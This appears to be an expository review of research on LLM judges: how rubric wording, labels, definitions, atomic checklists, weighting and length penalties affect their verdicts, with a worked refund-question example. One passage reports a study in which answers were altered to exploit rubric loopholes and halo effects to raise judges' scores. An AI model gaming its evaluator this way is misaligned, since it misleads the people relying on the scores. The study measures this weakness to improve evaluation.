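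*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports similar evidence for pairwise judging. When judges wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers to that question, their verdicts became more consistent across pairs. But the judges wrote the rubrics themselves, so the greater consistency doesn't show whether they applied the standard that the prompt's writer wanted.

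*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether consistency and correctness rise together. The panel of five judges included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and all five ran at low reasoning settings. Han and Kim split existing rubrics into clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite only those. For comparison, they had it rewrite an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

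On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert scores, the rewriting raised the judges' chance-corrected agreement with one another from 0.577 to about 0.646. Rewriting the other clauses produced almost none of this gain, so it mattered which clauses were clarified. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change (−0.007). On medical conversations and on dialogues, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that the researchers had set in advance.

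Clearer criteria did not bring the verdicts closer to people's, but this does not necessarily support the second explanation, because the editor never had the human scores and could not ask anyone what a clause was for. It could replace a vague clause with a precise one, but it could not check whether the experts had used the same precise version. In the refund example, a model could clarify "helpful" as "includes the next step the customer should take." All five judges might then agree on B, which would suit only one of the four authors.

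### Reversing the criterion

A more demanding test is to change a criterion so that the correct verdict changes too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) did this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria that clinicians wrote for each conversation. A small model, Mistral 7B, rewrote one criterion per conversation to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each answer against the original criterion and against the reversed one. It reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma 7B and 32.2% of those written by Llama 3.1 8B.

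The breakdown of these figures weakens the apparent evidence that the judge mostly ignores its criterion. In 82.4% of Gemma's cases and 64.7% of Llama's, the judge decided that the answer met neither the original criterion nor its reversal. That can be correct. If the original is "recommends a low-dose diuretic" and the reversal is "advises against a low-dose diuretic", an answer that never mentions diuretics fails both. Only a strict negation, such as "does not recommend a low-dose diuretic", would require the verdict to flip, and the published results do not separate strict negations from looser opposites. The judge decided that an answer met both versions, which would almost always be an error, in only 0.8% of Gemma's cases and 3.1% of Llama's. The judge also ran at a setting that makes its output vary, and the test had no repeat run to measure how many verdicts would have changed by chance.

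A companion test by Bagaria and colleagues is easier to interpret. They left the criterion unchanged and had Mistral write two answers, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both answers right in 37.7%, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave the two answers the same verdict in the rest. About 60% of its individual verdicts were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the pairs may have been faulty, but this judge was evidently poor at applying criteria of any kind, so its failures are weak evidence of how a stronger judge would respond to a reversed criterion.

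In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more capable judges with a smaller change. They kept each rubric's descriptions but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same assessment under a different number. Like Lukassen and colleagues, they used a repeat run as a baseline, and they measured how far agreement fell below that baseline when they reversed the scale.

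On SummEval, GPT-5.4 repeated its own score 86.2% of the time and gave the equivalent score on the reversed scale 81.9% of the time, about 4 percentage points less often. Gemma 4 31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time, but its agreement fell by 17 points when the scale was reversed. Across seven judges and five collections, agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations, though often only slightly. GPT-5.4's agreement did not fall on one collection but fell by 16 points on another, which used a ten-point scale. Judges seem to have learned that high numbers mean good answers, and explicitly telling them otherwise does not completely remove that association.

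### Standards that depart from what the judge has learned

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a judge's training can limit the effect of a written standard. In the study, 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labeled users' requests as safe or unsafe under a policy in the prompt. The policy covered five subjects, such as self-harm and misinformation, and allowed neutral information about most of them.

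Deleting the policy changed the judges' average accuracy by no more than 0.02. This matches the 2024 result for familiar qualities. The policy resembled those used by large developers, so the judges could apply something close to it without reading it.

The researchers then wrote two policies that departed from the usual one. Under the first, every mention of self-harm was safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under the second, any mention of the five subjects was unsafe, even a request for support resources on self-harm. On a set of requests in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although more than 15% should have changed.

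They could usually follow unusual instructions. Under a deliberately absurd policy that classed only ball sports as unsafe, most judges scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless subjects. Most also followed the policy when it classed harmful requests as safe, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of these cases wrong.

A neutral prompt that replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the category numbers 1 and 2 more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed under the two altered policies. Alloula and colleagues attribute this to the judges' learned association with the idea of safety. But the neutral prompt also listed, subject by subject, what belonged in each category, whereas the original described levels of severity and left the judge to combine them. Clearer rules could account for part of the increase. More changes did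 not always mean more correct verdicts. Under the policy that relaxed self-harm and banned sexual content, the judges' balanced accuracy on requests rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. Under the stricter policy, when they judged models' replies as well as the requests, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

Safety is also an unusually hard case because developers train models to keep to safety rules when a user tries to talk them out of it, so some resistance may be intended. A judge's preference for thorough answers is probably weaker than its adherence to safety rules. Alloula and colleagues found that judges differ in how far they adapt, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most adaptable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. A judge's agreement with human labels under the ordinary policy did not predict how well it would adapt.

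### When the label outweighs the definition

The effect of neutral category names suggests that a familiar word can compete with the definition beside it. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) isolated this effect in small open versions of the decision models that Rao and Callison-Burch used as judges. A developer gives such a model several options, each with a short label and a definition.

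On ordinary classification tasks, one model, LAYA-TD, had an accuracy of 0.849 with labels and definitions, and 0.856 with the definitions deleted. It could use the definitions, since it reached 0.797 when the labels were just A and B. When the researchers attached each definition to the wrong label, accuracy fell to 0.136 because the model followed the labels rather than the definitions.

They also built a test in which the rule appeared only in the definition. The model had to sort customer-support tickets into "escalate" and "hold", with a definition such as "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for money back." These meaningful labels lowered LAYA-TD's accuracy to 74%, from 89% with the labels A and B.

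To find the cause, Azizi and colleagues changed one line of code so that the label no longer entered the model's input. The effect vanished, and accuracy stayed at 89% whatever the options were called. When they added the labels to the input of a second model, which had never received them, the effect appeared there too. But on the ordinary tasks, where the labels were informative, removing them lowered LAYA-TD's accuracy from 0.849 to 0.807.

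Two general-purpose language models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, also gained 12 and 15 percentage points on the ticket test when A and B replaced the meaningful labels. These are small models that chose between options by comparing probabilities, and the labels named actions and classes, not qualities of an answer. The study did not test whether a frontier judge given an unusual definition of "helpful" would follow the definition or the word. But the results make it plausible that the heading "Helpfulness" would weaken the effect of a careful definition written under it.

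### Explicit rules and judges that reason

Judges that write out their reasoning first can follow an explicit rule much more closely. Pan and colleagues tested this with the rule they applied to MultiPref's ratings, which says that the winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They instructed the judges not to add weights or count which answer won more criteria. They also gave the judges the exact result on each of five criteria, to remove any difficulty in reading the answers.

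Six open-weight judges without a reasoning step handled every clear case correctly, but in the 1,345 cases with a conflict they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Whenever a judge chose the same answer in both orders, it was the one that had won more criteria, although the prompt had forbidden choosing on that basis. With reasoning switched on, three judges broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements.

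Results were worse when the judges had to assess real answers. The researchers gave them the explicit rule and pairs from MultiPref on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgements, and two open-weight judges did so in 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. The judges may have applied the rule correctly but assessed the criteria differently from the raters, which a rule about combining criteria cannot correct. For example, the raters may have thought one answer more truthful and the other more helpful, while the judge found both equally truthful.

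*JudgeProfile* (2026) attributes disagreement over pairs in which neither answer is objectively wrong to the different weights judges give to attributes such as clarity and detail. Its 21 judges often agreed about which answer was clearer or more detailed, even when they chose different winners. The researchers kept the judges' assessments of the attributes and learned new weights from a set of reference verdicts. On pairs not used to learn the weights, agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, a better result than giving the judges a written rubric.

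This fits the second explanation well, since the judges observed the same qualities but prioritized them differently. It also shows a limit of the first, because part of what an author wants is a particular weighting of qualities, which is easier to infer from examples of the author's choices than to write down.

### The letter and the spirit of a guideline

Added text can also change verdicts in a way the author did not want. Suppose that, under a guideline, the refund judge must fail any answer that makes a false claim about refunds. A customer asks about a refund, and the assistant explains how to reset a password. The judge may note that the answer misses the question and still pass it, because it makes no false claim about refunds.

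Here the judge applied the guideline more literally than its author intended, rather than letting its own priorities override the text. A judge given only the word "helpful" would probably have failed the answer. Passing it is correct if the author wanted to count false statements about refunds, but a mistake if the author wanted to measure how often the assistant fails customers.

A judge that reads the guideline literally passes every failure the guideline doesn't name, so the failure rate it reports will tend to be too low. A judge that goes by its idea of the guideline's purpose can catch those failures, but it may also fail answers for reasons the author doesn't share. Adding a rule about unanswered questions would settle the password case but not an answer that mentions refunds in passing and then changes the subject, and no author can list every such case in advance.

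### Three kinds of added text

Much of the conflict between these experiments disappears once definitions of familiar words, missing facts and unusual standards are treated separately.

Defining a familiar word usually changes little, because a capable judge already has a similar definition. For example, "An accurate answer contains no false statements" would not help the refund judge reject C. A small effect here therefore doesn't show that the judge ignores its prompt. Such a definition may still make the scores more consistent, and defining less common qualities may help, as it did with the stories.

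Adding facts to a prompt can change verdicts considerably when the judge lacks them. Giving source texts to Kumar and colleagues' judges had this effect. Alloula and colleagues found a smaller effect with 194 English requests containing expressions or events from after July 2024. When they told the judges what these meant, the judges' average F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe requests they caught with the share of their warnings that were right, rose by 0.06. On the requests in four languages, explaining local terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew them.

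*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports on three LLM judges that graded essays from the Thai bar examination. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 when the prompt included the grading regulation and the model answer. It fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. GPT-5.4 Pro's average score also rose by 0.87 points without the regulation. These changes show that the judges used the documents, but agreement among judges does not show that their grades were correct. Human examiners agreed less with one another (0.36), even with both documents.

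A standard that conflicts with the usual one is the hardest to convey. "Mark an answer down for promising when the money will arrive" goes against the ordinary idea that more information helps a customer, so the judge may understand the sentence and still give B some credit for the promise. The safety experiments suggest that judges apply such standards only in part, and the ball-sports policy suggests that they do much better when a standard is strange but doesn't oppose something they have learned. An author who wants to control what the assistant promises therefore has more reason to test the judge than one who only needs the judge to apply the 30-day limit.

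## One overall judgement or many separate checks

After defining "helpful" for a task, a prompt writer has to decide whether to describe the whole standard in a single rubric and ask for one score, or split it into many yes-or-no checks and add up the results. Chen and colleagues call the second kind of rubric atomic, because each criterion covers only whether an answer does something, not how well. They place analytic rubrics between the two. These score a few broad qualities separately, as Feuer and colleagues did with their five criteria.

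For the refund judge, one check might be "Does the answer say that annual plans are refundable for 30 days?" That check contains the company's policy and leaves little to interpret. But somebody has to write such checks for every question, choose which ones to include, and decide how much each should count.

### Checks that experts write for each question

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), at the chip company NVIDIA, used this approach for professional reports in *ProfBench*. They recruited 38 people with experience in physics, chemistry, finance or consulting to write 80 tasks they might give a junior colleague. In one task, an investment bank wants a detailed memo on how an international vaccine fund raised money on capital markets.

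The expert who set a task also wrote 15 to 60 criteria for it, each with a reason and a level of importance. One criterion is that the memo says a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so such checks aren't easy to write, even for experts.

The judge receives the answer and one criterion, and replies yes or no. It doesn't see the task, because each criterion has to make sense without the task. A critical criterion is worth 4 points, a major one 3, a minor one 2 and an additional one 1. The score is the share of the available points that the answer earns. An answer that meets one critical and one minor criterion but misses a major one gets 6 of 9 points, or 67%.

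HealthBench, the medical benchmark whose criteria Bagaria and colleagues reversed, also subtracts points. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed its 5,000 conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two sample criteria. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the calculation:

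score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

If a question has criteria worth +7, +5 and −8, an answer that meets the first and third scores (7 − 8) / 12, or about −0.08. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the benchmark then averages the conversation scores, giving each conversation equal weight however many criteria it has.

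Both benchmarks compare judges with experts using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by answering "met" every time. On ProfBench, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79.2 out of 100. When Wang and colleagues asked two more experts in the same field to mark some of the answers, the chance-corrected agreement among the experts was 0.91. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the judges clearly made mistakes that experts rarely make. Many of these mistakes cancelled out in the totals. The judge the researchers finally chose gave three models overall scores that differed from the experts' by 0.7 to 1.3 points.

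HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another much less. In a sample of 3,000 verdicts, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 between one physician and another. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians as well as they agreed with one another, but their low agreement shows that splitting a standard into checks does not guarantee that people will read each check the same way. Some checks are as open to interpretation as "helpful", such as ProfBench's style criterion "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use." GPT-4.1 scored only 65.8 on style criteria, compared with 79.8 on criteria about finding the right information.

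Separate checks make it easier to see what is wrong with an answer. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, a difference that one overall score would have hidden. Judging each criterion separately also prevents one kind of halo effect. The judge in *KWBench* (2026), a test of office and professional work, receives each criterion without the others, so it cannot pass an answer on one criterion because the answer did well on another.

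### RAND's comparison of five methods

The best evidence for keeping one rubric comes from the research organization RAND. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of asking a judge for a score:

- single rubric: one prompt with the task, the scoring scale and a description of each score;
- metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail;
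- list of items: the judge checks one required element at a time, and the results are summed;
- criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria;
- prompt optimization: a program called DSPy searches for wording that reduces errors on artificial examples.

They tested these on four collections that experts had graded: school essays (PERSUADE), replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers about specialized biology (BioTAQ), and records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table shows the average distance between the judges' scores and the experts', as a percentage of the scale, averaged here over the five judges. The researchers didn't use every method on every collection.

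| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Prompt optimization | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the smallest error on three of the four collections. Dev and colleagues think that larger models can handle several criteria at once, so splitting the criteria up helps little. They also suggest that rewriting a rubric can add noise and that the methods tuned on artificial examples fitted those examples too closely.

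RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single-rubric judges with weaker baseline models, which also used a single rubric. The gain therefore came from better models, and only the comparison between the rows of the table is evidence about how to arrange the criteria.

The exception in the table is BioTAQ. Experts had graded each of its answers against a separate list of 1 to 22 items, and the item-by-item method did best there on average. It cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and helped the two smaller OpenAI models, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric. There were only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be chance.

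On PERSUADE, by contrast, the experts had given each essay one overall score, so a judge with a single rubric copied their procedure. A model had created the decomposed criteria by splitting up the general rubric, and their weights were fitted to 85 artificial examples. Nobody had written checks for the individual essay questions. RAND's result is therefore good evidence against splitting a general rubric mechanically, but not much evidence about checks like ProfBench's. The study also left out models that reason before answering.

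### What a list leaves out

A judge given a list of criteria may pay less attention to everything that isn't on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, call this criteria loophole bias. To test for it, they had a model alter answers to exploit gaps in a rubric, then counted how often the judge's score rose by more than a set amount. In creative writing, with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, this happened in 27% of cases with altered answers and 15% with unaltered ones. With GPT-4o mini, it happened in 15% and 4%.

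The same study found a halo effect, which it calls criteria entanglement. When the researchers altered creative-writing answers to exploit it, DeepSeek-R1 gave higher scores in 34% of cases, against 8% without the alteration. Both effects were usually weaker in role-playing dialogues, where the judge deducted points for specific faults and scored each dimension separately. But the two judges that reasoned first were still vulnerable there. DeepSeek-R1 gave higher scores in 25% of cases when answers were altered to exploit loopholes, up from 13% without the alteration.

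Li and colleagues also compared the two arrangements, using dialogues with up to 20 known faults. When a judge assessed every dimension together, it never found more than about 15 faults, however many there were. Assessing one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

A longer list leaves less out, but somebody still has to decide what belongs on it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied this using legal tasks that involved reviewing documents for business deals. Each task came with 58 to 73 expert criteria, such as whether the summary gives the total contract value of $43.2 million. They had GPT-5.6 Sol propose criteria from the task and its documents, without showing it the experts' list. It searched in several ways, for example by going through each contract provision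 or following a company's name from one document to another.

On four tasks kept for testing, the model produced between 336 and 478 candidates per task, which together covered 87.6% of the expert criteria. The difficulty came when the researchers cut each pool to a usable length:

| Criteria kept | Covered by automatic ranking | Covered when choosing with the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
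| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

So 30 well-chosen candidates could cover most of what the experts wanted, but the automatic method didn't find them. It favored candidates that resembled many others in the pool, which tends to select several versions of the same check. A better method might cover much more of what they wanted with the same candidates. The study is also small, and it used a model, without human review, to determine whether two criteria meant the same thing.

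Still, the result fits the first explanation of why "helpful" fails. A capable model can list almost everything an answer might contain, but it can't identify which items matter to the author.

### One rule alone and the same rule in a set

Once an author has a list of checks, the judge can apply each one in a separate call or all of them together, and the results can differ. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asks whether melatonin, a sleep aid, is safe for a 10-year-old and wants a simple answer. The assistant says that melatonin is generally safe for short-term use, gives a dose, and adds that it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks.

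Claude Haiku 5.5 judged a reply against one rule, which allows information but not regulated advice, such as medical advice. It found a violation because the reply recommended a specific course for a child. It then judged the same reply against 57 rules, including this one. It considered the dose again but concluded, "I don't see major violations here", and found that the reply broke no rule.

Liao and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, tested six judges on 500 exchanges, using up to 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave. They counted a judge as inconsistent when its verdict on a whole set of rules conflicted with its verdicts on the separate rules, for example when it found that an exchange followed the set but broke one of the rules in it. The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with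 two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Part of this growth comes from false positives adding up across checks. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks, and its errors are independent. Across 57 checks, it would report at least one violation in 68% of faultless answers (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). A judge that reads the whole set at once and correctly finds no violation would then count as inconsistent with the separate checks.

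That can't explain everything, because the judges also reached different verdicts on individual rules when they read the rules together. They added up these verdicts correctly, but between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, had a significantly different violation rate inside the full set. Nearly all of these changes were towards leniency. The affected rules included some that OpenAI treats as its most important, such as trying to prevent imminent harm.

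The study has no correct answers to show which verdict was right. The separate verdict seems better in the melatonin case. But the rules also include "Be creative" and "Be warm", and a judge given only "Be creative" might fail a plain answer about refunds that nobody wanted to be creative. Some of the largest changes involved style rules like these, where seeing the other rules may have helped the judge recognize that a rule didn't matter much.

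Liao and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Requiring a written verdict on every rule before the final one made three judges more consistent and two less so, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
- Adding OpenAI's ranking of the rules by importance also helped three judges and made the same two worse.
- Training the judge Gemma 4 31B to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%.
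- Having a model revise the rules made about a fifth of the cases consistent and 4% inconsistent. The two revised sets stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

Ordinary checklists have the same problem. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging criteria one at a time with judging them all together on HealthBench, with no more than ten criteria per conversation. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the two methods gave the same verdict on 89% of the criteria, but they agreed on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance was not the main cause of the differences. In one example, changing only the order of the list reversed a verdict.

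Both methods are in use. HealthBench, ProfBench and KWBench check criteria one at a time, while *CoCA* (2026), a study of training with rubrics, had its judge assess the whole list in one call. Two scores for the same answer on the same rubric may therefore not be comparable if the judges used different methods.

### How weights can bring length back

Splitting "helpful" into checks removes the vague word but not necessarily the advantage of longer answers. About 70% of the HealthBench criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used give points for including something. Each additional sentence is therefore another chance to gain points, and the answer loses points only if the sentence meets a negative criterion.

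The refund question shows how this works. Suppose the author wants short answers for a phone screen, and writes these checks with HealthBench's kind of scoring:

| Check | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a refund is still possible | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the 30-day limit | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that 10 days are left | 2 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to claim | 3 | No | Yes |
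| Says when the money will arrive | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions monthly plans | 1 | No | Yes |
| Makes a false statement about refunds | −8 | No | No |
| Has more than 30 words | −2 | No | Yes |

The positive points add up to 18. Answer A gets 10 / 18, or 56%, and B gets (18 − 2) / 18, or 89%. Answer C, with its false limit and its length, gets −10 / 18. The checks put C last, as every author wanted, but they rank B above A, although this author prefers A and included a penalty for length. Every verdict in the table is correct, but the four small content checks are worth 8 points together, so the length penalty would have to be more than 8 to put A above B.

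A better remedy is to delete those four checks, since this author doesn't need the things they check for. That leaves 10 positive points, and A scores 100% to B's 80%. An author who wanted fewer follow-up messages would keep the checks and drop the penalty. The checks and weights specify the preference that "helpful" left out, so an author who includes a check for everything a good answer could contain will favor B, even without intending to.

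The effect of length on scores varies. Wang and colleagues changed GPT-5's verbosity setting on ProfBench. Answers that were 31% shorter scored 3.0 points lower, and answers that were 32% longer scored 1.1 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote nearly six times as much as OpenAI's o3 but scored 46.6% to o3's 61.4%. Length alone does little to raise a score because an answer can only earn points for content that the experts asked for.

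Length can matter more on HealthBench. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, found that most of the points its base model failed to earn were for omissions and not for harmful content. A companion test, HealthBench Professional, now corrects for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, in which s is the original score on a scale where 1 is full marks, and ℓ is the answer's length in characters:

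adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, so each 1,000 characters above 2,000 lower the score by 2.9 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, the KMed report uses a larger c, and the deduction is 7.8 points. On that set, KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters per answer and had an adjusted score of 25.3, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 1,700 characters and had an adjusted score of 41.2. The formula implies original scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the correction reversed their order.

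Whether this makes the ranking fairer depends on what the extra characters contained. *MDIA* (2026), which describes another medical system, counters that good clinical answers often need 2,000 to 3,000 characters. When its developers instructed the system to write less, its score rose with GPT-5.4 as the judge but fell with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They propose asking clinicians how quality changes with length before setting a penalty. A check for unneeded content would also avoid penalizing necessary warnings.

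### Which arrangement suits which task

Separate checks suit tasks where the author knows the questions in advance and can say what a correct answer must contain. The refund limit and most of ProfBench's criteria are good examples. Writing the checks is worth the effort when many models or versions answer the same questions. The results also show which requirement each one missed. Smaller judges may gain the most, as they did on BioTAQ.

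One overall judgement works better when the parts of an answer affect one another. A long introduction to an essay may be justified if the argument uses it well later, but a judge that checks each part alone can't take this into account. A single rubric is also the natural choice when the judge has to match overall scores given by humans. It is often the only practical choice for live customer questions, because nobody can write checks for questions that haven't arrived yet.

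If the author chooses separate checks, they then have to decide whether to run them in separate calls. Separate calls make sense for facts and firm prohibitions that should hold whatever else the answer does. Where one rule limits another, the judge needs to see both in the same call. A check such as "Is the answer brief?" should include its exceptions, for instance that safety warnings don't count towards the length. Liao and colleagues similarly included any rule that the rule under test referred to.

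How the checks are combined into a score also matters. HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, while PhysicianBench, another medical test, counts a case as solved only if it passes every checkpoint, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes. Partial credit lets an answer make up for a serious error with several minor points. Requiring every check to pass prevents this, but it magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the checks that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer will pass all 12 checks only 54% of the time (0.95¹²).

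Authors can also combine the two arrangements. The refund judge could first check each answer against the policy in its prompt and reject any that contains a false statement about refunds. It could then compare the remaining answers using a short rubric that specifies how much detail the customer should get. Answer C would fail the first step however thorough it was, and the choice between A and B would depend on the author's stated preference rather than how many points each answer covered.

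## How to write an explicit criterion

Whichever arrangement the author of the refund judge chooses, somebody has to put into words what "helpful" left out. One way to do this has eight steps:

1. Grade real answers, and write down why each one passed or failed.
2. State who will read the answers and what they are for.
3. Give the judge the facts it needs to check them.
4. Replace each adjective with something a reader can point to in the answer.
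5. Say what does not count.
6. Say which requirement wins when two conflict.
7. Add a few examples close to the pass mark.
8. Let the judge answer "cannot tell".

Practical guides recommend most of these steps, but the experimental evidence for them is uneven. It is strongest for supplying facts.

### Grade real answers first

People who word a criterion before reading any outputs have to guess what the outputs will get wrong. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine people who build products with LLMs ran into this problem. They used EvalGen, a tool in which a model suggests criteria and the user edits them and marks sample outputs as good or bad. The tool then selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. The outputs were lists of up to three well-known names that a model had picked out of each of 100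 tweets.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some found a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of and wanted to add a criterion for it. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require this only of most names.

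Grading also showed that people meant different things by the same rule. All the participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should leave out Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike". Another wanted "Nike" in the output, without the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and so matched only the second person's grades.

Only two of the nine participants chose to grade before seeing or writing any criteria, and both found it very useful. Another participant, who hadn't done so, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. *Writing good evaluators*, a guide from the software company Langfuse, recommends labelling 10 to 20 real cases before writing the prompt. These numbers come from experience rather than experiments.

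An author could skip the grading and have a model write the criteria, but the results can be poor. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three judges human-checked rubrics and model-generated ones. On one collection of answer pairs, the judges chose the answer people preferred 78% to 80% of the time with the human-checked rubrics and 50% to 56% of the time with the generated ones, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was smaller on a second collection, at 61% to 63% with the human-checked rubrics and 55% to 58% with the generated ones.

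Models are more useful for suggesting criteria that a person then selects and edits. In a study by Shankar and colleagues, eight of nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. In a separate test on product descriptions, four checks based on criteria the researchers had chosen caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. But both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions, and on a medical task the two methods caught the same share of bad outputs.

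### Why a criterion cannot be finished in advance

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more grading would cure criteria drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and those outputs change whenever a developer changes the model or its instructions. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones did not settle. Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study shows that criteria change early on but can't show whether they would settle later. Still, someone writing criteria can't be sure they cover a kind of mistake that no model has made yet.

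Changing a criterion doesn't always improve it. The participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realized that the strict rule was pointless, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. If people write down why they change each criterion, they can later tell which reason applied.

Anyone who changes a criterion has to regrade earlier answers. One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades. A judge tuned to match such grades would apply a standard that the grader had already abandoned. *RubricCraft* (2026) names EvalGen as its closest precedent.

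### One expert's verdicts and reasons

If several people do the grading, their disagreements can end up in the criterion. In his guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, recommends relying on one "principal domain expert", such as a lawyer for a legal tool or the customer service director for a support chatbot. The expert marks each answer as pass or fail and explains why in a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. Husain starts with about 30 examples and adds more until they stop revealing new kinds of failure.

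He prefers pass or fail to a five-point scale because nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, and because having to choose makes experts spell out what they expect. The critique covers what the verdict leaves out, such as a minor fault in an answer that passed.

Husain used this method with Honeycomb, a company whose assistant turns plain-language questions into database queries. A user asked for the slowest trace, which is the record of one request's path through a system. Phillip Carter, the company's expert, failed the assistant's query because it found the longest duration but did not group the results by trace, so it couldn't show which trace was slowest. His verdict and critique went into the judge prompt as an example, along with a description of the query language and some guidelines. After three rounds of revision, the judge and Carter agreed in more than 90% of cases.

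The 90% agreement comes from one product and one expert, and it may partly reflect the judge's influence on Carter. His spreadsheet included the judge's critique and verdict on each query. He said that reading the judge's reasoning made him realize he had been inconsistent about some edge cases. That may have improved his standard, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence that the judge had learned his original standard.

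Critiques can also teach a judge preferences the author doesn't want it to have. One of Husain's example critiques passes the answer "The capital of France is Paris" but adds that the assistant could have offered other interesting facts. A judge with several such critiques in its prompt might start to reward unrequested detail. Authors should therefore reread their critiques for unwanted preferences.

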